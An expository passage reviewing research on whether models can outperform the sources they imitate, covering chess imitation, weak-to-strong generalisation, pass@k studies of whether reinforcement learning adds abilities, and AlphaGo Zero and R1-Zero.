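Zhang and colleagues also proved that a model trained on just one source can outperform it, if that source knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random. So a student can score higher than the teacher whose sampled answers it learned from, without any other source of ability. In a dispute about distillation, a developer therefore cannot rule out a particular teacher by showing that the student beat it. A fair comparison would at least run both models at the same sampling temperature.

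### Chess players beaten by their imitator

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on games from Lichess, a free chess site. They trained networks of 50 million parameters to predict the next character in the written record of a game. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, a second up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. None received the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

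At a temperature of 0.001, the first two networks had ratings of roughly 1450 to 1500. The first network was about 450 points above the best player in its training data. Under the usual rating formula, a player with that advantage scores about 93% against the weaker one. At higher temperatures the advantage disappeared, as the theory predicts.

The researchers calculated these ratings from 300 games per network against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three reduced levels. They had estimated Stockfish's ratings from games against bots that imitate human players. An error of 100 points would hardly affect the first result, but it would remove about half of the second network's lead of about 200 points.

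Lowering the temperature made little difference in most positions. It raised the first network's chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This is what one would expect if weak players play reasonably for much of a game and then lose it through a blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so the most common move is usually not a blunder. Even at the lower temperature, the network chose the move Stockfish rated best only 29.6% of the time, compared with 22.6% at a temperature of 1.

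The third network did not rise above 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. The stronger players may have shared gaps in their understanding. In support of this, the researchers found that stronger players' moves varied less in common positions. But they did not rule out the simpler explanation that a small network playing without seeing the board may not get much beyond 1500, whatever games it learns from.

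Zhang and colleagues warn against reading the result as evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise. Their networks reached a level of play not seen in the training data mostly by making the same good moves that weak players made, more consistently.

### Choosing the right source and combining several

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish the cancelling of errors, which they call denoising, from two other effects, selection and generalisation. To study all three, they invented a world of fictional people, places and facts, and simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. They then trained language models on text by these experts. Because every name was fictional, the models could not have learned the facts in pretraining.

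In the denoising case, each expert was right about only 20% of the facts, and the experts' errors were independent. A model trained on 100 of these experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

Selection works even when non-experts share their misconceptions, provided that people write more about what they know. This breaks the premise that every source is equally likely to have supplied a given answer. Imagine a lawyer and a cryptographer who are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 20% of the time in the other's, for an average of 55%. If each writes 80% of the text about their own field, a perfect imitator is right in either field with probability

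$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 76\%$$

The imitator beats both people without any change of temperature. If they wrote equally often about both fields, it would be right 55% of the time, like them. Abreu and colleagues give a general condition for two sources $a$ and $b$. Let $r_a(x)$ be source $a$'s expected score on question $x$, and $g_a(x)$ its share of the text about that question. The imitator can beat both sources only if, on average over the test,

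$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))(g_a(x) - g_b(x))\big] > 0$$

For an imitator to outperform its sources, the better sources on a question must tend to write more about it. In the experiments, models reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own subjects.

Selection probably explains much of why a chatbot seems to know more than any person. It can discuss both contract law and cryptography because lawyers and cryptographers have written about them, and no individual has mastered everything in the training data. The chatbot can therefore answer a wider range of questions than any one of its sources, but somebody already knew each answer.

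In generalisation, the imitator answers questions that no single expert could. Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that required two facts known to different experts, comparable to asking where a company's founder was born when one expert knows who founded it and another knows the founder's birthplace. A model with 1 billion parameters answered 34% of these correctly, against 20% for simple guessing strategies. It had been trained on 80,000 two-step questions that individual experts could answer, and its accuracy rose steadily with the amount of this training. Varying the wording of the single facts raised accuracy to 37%.

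The model's accuracy rose above 60% when it could write down the intermediate step. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing down the step turns the problem back into selection, because some expert knows each of the two written steps. A reasoning trace can thus lead to a conclusion that none of the sources held, even if every step is familiar. That makes it harder to argue that a model's result must be old because all its parts are old.

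The taxonomy leaves out "skill discovery", the paper's term for a model finding a way of doing something that no combination of its sources contains. None of these experiments shows skill discovery from imitation alone.

### Weak teachers and strong students

The premise that training makes the model reproduce its sources' answers can also fail, because a student may not copy its teacher's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave this idea its best-known test. They were interested in how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so they used small models as stand-ins for the people. A small model labelled examples, often wrongly, and a much larger pretrained model learned from the labels. They measured the result as the performance gap recovered:

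$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher's score}}$$

The ceiling is the score the same large model gets when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60, the student scores 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered 50% of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. An extra training term that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. GPT-4 recovered much less of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. On that task, its accuracy rose and then fell during training as it began to copy the weak model's errors.

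Later theoretical work explained part of the effect. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, considered a student that fits the weak teacher's answers $f_w$ as closely as it can, ending up with answers $f_s$. If the student can represent the truth $f^*$, and the functions available to it form a convex set (so that any average of two of them is also available), then

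$$\lVert f_s - f^* \rVert^2 \leq \lVert f_w - f^* \rVert^2 - \lVert f_s - f_w \rVert^2$$

The student's squared error is smaller than the teacher's by at least the squared distance between their answers, so the guaranteed gain comes from the student's failure to copy the teacher perfectly. If the student is flexible enough to reproduce every mistake, that distance is zero and the inequality does not guarantee any gain. Real language models do not satisfy the assumptions exactly, but the inequality is consistent with the drop in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw when training went on too long.

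The student, GPT-4, had learned most of what it needed in pretraining, and the labels from the weak teacher, GPT-2, mainly indicated which task to perform. The teacher therefore deserves only part of the credit for the student's score. This is a particularly clear case of elicitation, because the teacher lacked the ability that the student showed.

### When the teacher explains everything

Distillation sometimes accounts for a very high level of performance. Chess programs normally examine many continuations before they choose a move. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to play without looking ahead. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced about 15 billion estimates. A network with 270 million parameters learned to predict these estimates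 and played the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

Against people on Lichess, the network trained to imitate Stockfish reached a rating of 2895 in fast games, which only the very best human players attain. It did considerably worse against other chess programs and remained weaker than Stockfish. The network could reach this rating without beating its teacher, because Stockfish was already far stronger than any human and the network absorbed much of its judgement.

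The case also shows that a true description of the training data can mislead. One could say that the network learned from human chess, because the positions came from human games, but Stockfish supplied the evaluations that made it strong. Anyone who compared the network with the players in those games would have thought it had outperformed those it imitated, when it was imitating Stockfish, which was already superhuman, and had not outperformed it.

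### Prediction can be harder than writing

In all the experiments above, the imitator's advantage comes from how it uses what its sources knew. Yudkowsky (2023) argues more generally, in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. One of his examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. The writer only has to multiply 101 by 103 and put the result, 10,403, first. A model predicting what follows 10,403 has to work out the factors. If the primes have hundreds of digits, a computer can multiply them in a fraction of a second, but there is no known practical method for factoring the product.

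Yudkowsky also gives less artificial examples. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, which the researchers may not have been able to predict. A writer can spend hours on a passage that the model must predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. Even predicting a person's mistakes requires knowing things about them that they may not know themselves. Training on such texts would therefore keep rewarding improvement after the model reached human ability.

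Readers of the essay objected that little follows from this about what any actual model will learn. A perfect predictor would factor enormous numbers, but no real network comes close to perfect prediction, and a network's design and size may affect what it learns far more than the theoretical optimum does. Others replied that Yudkowsky had not claimed otherwise. On their reading, he was answering people who believe that human text limits models to human ability, and he only needed to show that the training target does not stop at human level.

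The reply is sound, but it limits what the argument shows. The argument removes one reason to expect a ceiling but gives no reason to expect that models will go past it. Lists of factored numbers are also a tiny part of the training text, so training provides little pressure to learn factoring. And a good predictor does not necessarily perform well. A model that has learned thoroughly how a weak chess player plays should predict that player's blunders, and will make them if someone asks it to continue the game. Any greater ability would stay hidden until a different prompt or further training brought it out.

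It is also a mistake to infer what a system is from how it was trained. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that people are predictors in the same sense as language models, because brains learn to predict what they will sense next. Describing people as predictors doesn't establish what they can or cannot do, and the same is true of language models.

### The argument from experience

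The most prominent opponents of this optimism are reinforcement learning researchers. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that AI agents will become superhuman mainly by learning from the results of their own actions. Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, quotes their view that in mathematics, coding and science, the knowledge that can be extracted from human data is rapidly approaching a limit. Silver raised a more fundamental objection in a lecture reported by Physics World, saying that giving a machine what people already know does not explain how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

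Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his part in founding reinforcement learning, defended a stronger position in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). He argued, roughly, that a system can't learn without some way to find out whether it was right. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward. In his view, a language model has only examples of what people said, and nothing in them makes one reply right and another wrong. It can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and it does not change when something unexpected happens during use.

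Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, replied that the model does make a prediction, about the next token, and that training corrects it when it is wrong. Sutton answered that a token is something the model should say, whereas a real prediction is about how the world will respond. The distinction is less sharp than he suggests. The results section in Yudkowsky's example records how the world responded to somebody's experiment, so a model that learns to predict it is learning about the world secondhand. During pretraining, however, the model cannot choose its own experiments and see the outcomes.

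Patel also replied that imitation and experience work well together, because imitation supplies the early successes that reinforcement learning needs. He mentioned models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. R1-Zero is another example of the combination. Sutton accepted that such systems have a goal in mathematics, but said that mathematics resembles planning, while systems have to learn facts about the physical world from the world itself.

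He also conceded that starting from human knowledge need not be bad. He argued against it on historical grounds, saying that researchers who began that way became attached to their methods, and more scalable ones overtook them. The self-taught Go program AlphaGo Zero is the usual example. This is a reasonable bet about which research programme will win in the long run, but it does not show that an imitator cannot outperform its sources. The chess networks trained on weak players' games outperformed those players without receiving any reward. In his later reflection, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel accepts several of Sutton's criticisms but maintains that imitation is continuous with reinforcement learning and complements it.

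Sutton's emphasis on consequences has better support where a system must act over many steps. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied controllers, such as those that steer robots, whose actions vary continuously instead of coming from a fixed list. They proved that in some systems, even stable ones, any smooth, deterministic imitator of a smooth, deterministic expert makes larger errors in use than on the expert's data, and that the ratio between the two grows exponentially with the length of the task. If a deviation grew by 10% at every step, for instance, it would be 117 times as large after 50 steps. The proof covers certain worst cases, and imitators that differ greatly in form from the expert can avoid the problem. Still, an imitator that looks almost perfect on recorded examples may perform far worse than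 the expert it learned from.

### Can a model learn to learn by imitation?

A more specific objection is that imitation can copy what a learner knows but not the process of continual learning, by which it goes on acquiring knowledge and skills while in use. A language model trained on the complete record of a program that taught itself chess over millions of games might learn to imitate the program at any stage the record covers. But suppose the model's parameters are then fixed, as they usually are once a model is in use, and it has to keep improving past the end of the record. The original program improved by changing its parameters millions of times, and the imitator would have to reproduce the effects of all those changes while its own parameters stayed the same.

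Defenders of language models answer that a model can write notes to itself. Each new token then depends on everything the model has written so far, so it can build on earlier conclusions even though its parameters are fixed. Sceptics respond that the notes help only if the model can understand them. A page about eigenvectors is useless to someone who does not know what a matrix is. A person can overcome this through weeks of study, which change the brain, but a model with fixed parameters is equally unprepared each time it reads the page. The defenders' best reply is that reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations it can use, building up a difficult idea from ones it already has.

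The alternative, letting the parameters change during use, is not a solved problem either. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes how new learning can erase old skills and how earlier learning can leave a network less able to acquire new ones.

An experiment could narrow the disagreement about notes. Researchers would remove an entire branch of mathematics from a model's training data, then give the model textbooks on it and unlimited room for notes, and see whether it could solve problems that go beyond the books. Filtering out every trace of the subject would be difficult, and training a capable model from scratch would be expensive. Without such a test, a model's success with a new textbook is hard to interpret, because most of the ideas may already have been in its pretraining data.

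## Does reinforcement learning add abilities the base model lacked?

R1-Zero became far better at competition mathematics during reinforcement learning, although no teacher supplied any reasoning traces. Training may only have made the model more likely to give answers it could already give occasionally. In that case, the ability came from pretraining, and so from the people (and some AI models) who wrote the pretraining text. Or trial and error may have led the model to answers it had practically no chance of giving before, as Silver and Sutton expect of learning from experience. Reinforcement learning would then have added a new ability.

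A score based on one attempt per problem cannot show whether reinforcement learning added an ability or made an existing one more reliable, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will usually fail its one attempt. Researchers therefore give the base model many attempts at each problem and check whether it ever succeeds.

### Counting attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. When $p$ is 1%, pass@k is 15% with 16 attempts, 72% with 128 and 92% with 256.

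In practice nobody knows $p$. Researchers collect $n$ attempts, count the number $c$ that are correct, and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ attempts that contain no correct one. With 10 attempts, of which 2 are correct, and $k = 3$, the fraction is 56/120, so the estimate is one minus that, or 53%. Using the observed success rate of 20% in the simpler formula would give 49%, and that method underestimates on average.

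A benchmark score averages pass@k over many problems, so the ranking of two models can depend on $k$. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and after reinforcement learning it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The trained model scores 60% to the base model's 1% with one attempt per problem, but the base model scores 92% with 256 attempts, while the trained model stays at 60%.

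### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, each with a version that other groups had trained with RLVR. The six benchmarks ranged from school word problems to AIME. They made similar comparisons for programming and for mathematics problems with images, where the starting models had already received some post-training. Both models in a pair got the same prompt and usually between 128 and 1,024 attempts at each problem.

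Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20 and the starting model solved 23, including all but one of those 20.

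The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model themselves and tested it on 821 competition problems they kept out of the training set.

| Training steps | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the improvement on the first attempt came in the first 150 steps, when the number of solvable problems hardly changed, and that number declined only later. On the easier MATH-500 benchmark, versions trained with six reinforcement learning algorithms all scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts (96.4 to 97.4%, against 96.2%). These experiments are therefore stronger evidence that reinforcement learning added few solvable problems than that it removes them. They also show that training left much of the base model's potential unused, since the trained models' first-attempt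 scores remained more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also measured how surprising the base model found the trained model's answers. Their measure, perplexity, is low when a model gives high probability to each token of an answer. If $p_1, \dots, p_T$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the answer's $T$ tokens, each in light of the problem and the tokens before it, then

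$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T)^{-1/T}$$

The trained model's answers had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so they were like answers the base model already tended to write. This test covered only two problems.

They contrast this with DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, which kept its lead over its base model at large $k$. They conclude that distillation can bring in new ways of reasoning and that current reinforcement learning does not. But the distilled model learned from a far larger model's traces, so the comparison partly reflects how much information each method supplied.

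### Lucky guesses

Pass@k counts an answer as correct even if the reasoning behind it is wrong, and on some tests this is a serious problem at large $k$. Every answer on AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing has a 64% chance of finding the right one in 1,024 attempts, and a 99.97% chance in 8,192. Models do not guess uniformly, but a model whose wrong answers vary widely has more chances to be right by accident than one that repeats the same wrong answer.

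Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand on problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model solved 25 such school word problems, and 24 of them had at least one solution with correct reasoning. On AIME, the same was true of 5 out of 6 problems, after they removed easily guessed problems and set aside one ambiguous case. The trained model's figures were similar.

These checks seem to have been lenient. One of the two answers the study prints as examples of the base model's correct reasoning concerns how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model eventually sets up the right equation, but it adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and then writes 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, giving the correct answer, 73. The model evidently knew a suitable method, but making only one of the errors would have given it the wrong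 answer.

The base models also caught up on programming, which is better evidence for the sceptical view because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

### The invisible leash

There is a theoretical reason to expect a limit. Many versions of reinforcement learning reward correct answers but penalise the model for moving away from the starting model's probabilities. If $q(y|x)$ is the starting model's probability of answer $y$ to problem $x$, and $R(x,y)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the ideal result of such training is

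$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto q(y|x)\, e^{\beta R(x,y)}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^\beta$. If that factor is 1,000, a success rate of 1% becomes 91%, but a success rate of one in a billion becomes one in a million, and the problem remains out of reach for practical purposes.

Developers often drop the penalty, as Yue and colleagues did, and then the formula no longer applies. In practice, though, training still cannot reward an answer the model never produces. Yue and colleagues point out that the program AlphaGo Zero could learn Go from scratch, while a language model has vastly more possible outputs and depends on pretraining to produce anything sensible. If it departs far from what it learned in pretraining, it mostly writes nonsense, which earns no reward.

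In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested models before and after reinforcement learning to see which problems the models gained or lost the ability to solve. The tests covered mathematics, science, programming, logic and factual questions, with up to 16,384 attempts per problem.

| Model | Solved before and after | Only after | Only before | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2, 1.5B | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
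| Nemotron, 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2, 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses exceeded gains for every model, but some of both must be noise. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts may succeed in one test and fail in the next without having changed. Chance alone could easily produce Phi-4's 16 gains and 23 losses, but a split of 48 gains to 175 losses is far too lopsided to be explained that way.

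The ideal formula cannot explain these losses, because it never lowers the success rate on any problem. One likely cause is that the model uses the same parameters for all problems, so training on some changes its answers to others. Trained models also give the same answers more often across attempts. Wu and colleagues found that the ProRL model's final answers varied much less than its starting model's, which also gives it fewer lucky guesses. On AIME 2024, the starting model reached 93.3% with 8,192 attempts and an earlier ProRL version reached 83.3%, but with so many attempts, luck could explain part of the difference.

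ProRL is the best-known case for the view that reinforcement learning can add abilities. Its developers trained DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model for unusually long, periodically resetting the model from which the penalty measures departures. In the formula above, each reset allows training to multiply the odds again, so a long run could in principle reach answers that a short one could not. They reported that ProRL extended the range of problems the model could solve, particularly puzzles on which the starting model had done badly.

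Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's developers, found mixed results on such puzzles. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, including a larger graph-colouring one, ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tested. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL solved 28% of the problems with one attempt, compared with the starting model's 4%, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30% and the starting model 40%. ProRL therefore extended the model's abilities on particular tasks, but reduced the total number of problems it could solve.

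The same study includes a fairer comparison of imitation with reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of the same Qwen model on the same problems, one with SFT and the other with reinforcement learning. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored 40.8% with a single attempt, against 36.0% for SFT. With 256 attempts, SFT scored 66.9%, the original model 63.2%, and reinforcement learning 55.2%. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of solvable problems on four of six benchmarks, and SFT reduced it on none.

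### Steering a base model

If reinforcement learning mostly makes better use of existing abilities, a base model should improve a lot when it is made to use the right ability at the right time. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they found a direction in the base model's internal activity that made the model more likely to produce that kind of sentence.

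The base model then wrote the answers, with the reasoning model running alongside it. Whenever the two models predicted different next tokens, the program looked up which category the reasoning model was in and steered the base model in the corresponding direction. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, steering recovered about 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models on three mathematics tests, although the program steered only about 5 to 12% of tokens. For four models distilled from R1, it recovered 11%.

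The 76% shows that the base models could carry out most of the necessary steps, but not that they could have solved the problems without help. The reasoning model controlled when each step was used, and choosing when to check a result is itself an ability. The low figure for the distilled models fits the view that distillation adds new ways of reasoning, but the method might also have failed for another reason. All the models trained purely by reinforcement learning came from one project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, and all the purely distilled ones came from DeepSeek, so other differences between the two projects may have contributed to the gap.

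### Random rewards and contaminated tests

Some gains from reinforcement learning do not require correct rewards. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025), which Wu and colleagues discuss, reported that some Qwen models improved when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. Such rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so whatever produced the improvement must already have been in the model. Training may have strengthened existing habits that happened to work on these tests.

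Contamination appears to explain part of the effect. If Qwen's pretraining text included the test problems and their answers, any training that got the model to work in its usual way could help it recall memorised answers. The improvement would then be weak evidence of better reasoning and might disappear on problems written after the model's release.

This matters for the whole dispute because most of the evidence comes from Qwen models. Contamination also biases pass@k towards the sceptical view. A base model that has half-memorised a solution will probably produce it at least once in 256 attempts, and the problem will then count as one the model could solve by reasoning before reinforcement learning. A useful control would be to train a second copy of the model with random rewards and credit learning from correct answers only with the improvement beyond what that copy achieves.

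### From no successes to mastery

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, avoided contamination by inventing a programming language. They based it on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 online game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept any tape containing a given sequence of colours. The researchers wrote 742 of these puzzles for training and 100 for testing.

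A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only programs that passed every test case, failed because no program earned the reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases a program passed. This alone also stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. Training worked when they used partial credit for about the first 100 steps and then switched to the strict reward. The model succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 steps, then improved abruptly and eventually solved all the test puzzles.

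Failing 128 times does not prove that a model has no chance of success. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the relevant formula. After $K$ independent failures, the largest success rate that remains plausible at the 95% level is

$$p \leq 1 - 0.05^{1/K}$$

For 128 failures, the upper bound on the success rate is 2.3%, which is not very low. But if the 100 test puzzles were about equally hard, their failures can be pooled into 12,800, and the bound falls to about 0.02%. The true rate cannot be exactly zero, because a language model gives every text a nonzero probability. A program that typed at random would also eventually write every proof, so a useful definition of a new ability has to set some threshold. Going from less than one success in 4,000 attempts to near-certainty meets any reasonable threshold.

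The source of the ability is less clear. Nobody showed the model a solution, so it did not learn by copying one. It did get outside information, because partial credit on the researchers' test cases showed which failed programs were closer to working. The starting model had also already been through post-training and must have had some general programming skill. Even so, the result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build a working method that the starting model practically never produced. The method may be quite narrow, since one strategy seems to be enough for the whole family of puzzles.

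Sun and colleagues also tested how far learned skills carry over, using programs that simulate a bouncing ball. Models trained separately on rotating containers and rotating objects could often handle both at once, although performance fell as problems became more complex. They did much worse when a problem needed a different kind of idea, such as recognising starting conditions that make the ball repeat the same path forever.

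The way skills combine helps explain how both sides can be right. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a base model gets each of them right 10% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 100,000 attempts, so it will almost certainly fail in a sample of 256. If reinforcement learning raises each step to 90%, the model will solve the problem 59% of the time. Training has only made five existing skills more reliable, but by any practical test the model has a new ability.

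### Capability gain and self-distillation

Nath, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models*, tried to measure how much of a model's improvement was self-distillation, meaning here that the model had learned to give reliably an answer it could already find, and how much was capability gain. They looked at problems that the model failed on its first attempt before reinforcement learning and solved on its first attempt afterwards. If the model had solved a problem at least once in 16 attempts before reinforcement learning, they counted it as self-distillation, and if all 16 attempts had failed, as capability gain. They chose 16 because the model made 16 attempts per problem during training, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce what it samples.

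One study trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and tested them on ten benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming. Every model showed some capability gain, but self-distillation accounted for most of the progress at every size.

A cut-off of 16 attempts makes capability gain look larger than it is. A model with a 1% success rate fails 16 times in a row 85% of the time, so most such problems would count as new abilities if the model later solved them. With a cut-off of 256 attempts, only about 8% would. Since self-distillation dominated even with the lower cut-off, a stricter test would probably have strengthened the result. But these runs lasted only 256 training steps, and Sun and colleagues' model was still failing almost all the time after that many steps.

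### Hints and worked examples

A stronger model can also help a model get past repeated failures. In a second experiment, Nath and colleagues added a hint to the prompt whenever all of a model's attempts at a problem had failed. GPT-4o wrote the hints from human solutions, giving a general direction without revealing the steps. The training was designed to teach the model to succeed later without the hint. It raised average scores on mathematics benchmarks by up to 4% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

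Cai and colleagues gave more direct help. They had each model attempt every training problem 256 times to find those it could barely solve or not solve at all. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and they fine-tuned the student on the solutions before applying reinforcement learning. They repeated the procedure three times for each of five models. The average score at 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. There were 538 cases in which a starting model could not solve a test problem in 256 attempts. The trained models solved 226 of these and lost only 38 that the starting models had solved.

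Some of these figures look doubtful. One starting model, an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from a later version of R1, scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 15.2% on MATH-500. DeepSeek's earlier 7-billion-parameter distilled model had reached 55.5% on AIME. The test probably cut off the newer model's long answers or failed to parse them correctly. If so, some of the "new" abilities may just be shorter or better-formatted answers. For another model, the study counts 86 unsolved problems, but the model's benchmark scores imply 53.

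Even if the gains are real, they do not show that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities on its own. The teacher provided only a few solutions, but for exactly the problems where the student had nothing to learn from. The experiment has no version that uses the teacher's solutions alone, so it does not show how much reinforcement learning added to them.

### When each result holds

The sceptical result has mostly come from mathematics and programming problems that resemble the pretraining text. The starting model already solves many of them occasionally, the reward depends only on the final answer, and training often lasts just a few hundred steps. Under these conditions, reinforcement learning mainly makes the model more reliable at problems it could already solve, and most of its ability comes from pretraining. In models like ProRL that start from a distilled student, the ability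 also comes partly from the teacher.

New abilities have appeared when the starting model almost never succeeded and had help reaching its first successes. If the help was hints or worked solutions, whoever wrote them is partly responsible for the new ability. If it was partial credit, people supplied a measure of progress and the model found the solution. Long training alone may also be enough, as ProRL's gains on a few puzzles suggest, but only if the model occasionally succeeds.

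The largest model in any of these experiments had 72 billion parameters. Several of the runs lasted fewer than 500 steps, while DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model for more than 10,000. A long run on many kinds of task could strengthen enough separate skills to make combinations of them practical for the first time. It could also keep reducing the number of problems the model can solve, as Yue and colleagues saw between steps 150 and 450.

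## What happens when the teacher is removed?

The most direct way to test whether a model needed a teacher is to train another model without one. If the ability still appears, the teacher was not necessary. But "the teacher" can mean several things. DeepMind removed human games from the training of its Go program, DeepSeek removed example reasoning traces, and Microsoft tried to remove AI-written pages from its pretraining text. Each developer left other sources in place.

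### Go without human games

DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, built AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at Go. AlphaGo began by imitating human players, as Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. A network learned to predict strong players' moves from about 30 million positions in their games, and got the next move right 57% of the time. The researchers then had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

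AlphaGo's search worked better with the original network, which was trained on human games, than with the copy trained further by reinforcement learning. The researchers guessed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning had concentrated the copy on a single best one. This result made human games look hard to replace.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) replaced them a year later, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started with random parameters and played only against itself. Before each move it searched ahead, which gave it a probability $\pi_a$ for each move $a$ that was usually better than the network's first guess, $p_a$. Apart from a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large, training minimised

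$$L = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

where $z$ is the result of the game and $v$ is the network's forecast of it. The second term has the same form as the one Hinton and his co-authors used to make a student match its teacher. So AlphaGo Zero did have a teacher in the technical sense, but the teacher was the same network with time to search.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. Part of that margin came from a better network design, so the researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours.

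Go is the easy case for this kind of test. A program can apply the rules exactly and determine the winner. The scoring DeepMind used rules out draws, so however badly two copies of the network play, one of them wins and training has a success to reward. When a language model fails all 16 of its attempts at a mathematics problem, there is no success to reward. Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength at every stage, whereas someone has to find mathematics problems of the right difficulty.

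### Reasoning without example traces

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-known attempt to do something similar with a language model. DeepSeek started with the V3 base model and a short prompt template that told it to put its reasoning in one pair of tags and its answer in another. A program rewarded correct answers and correct use of the tags. Each of the about 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so the model learned from roughly 5 million of its own attempts.

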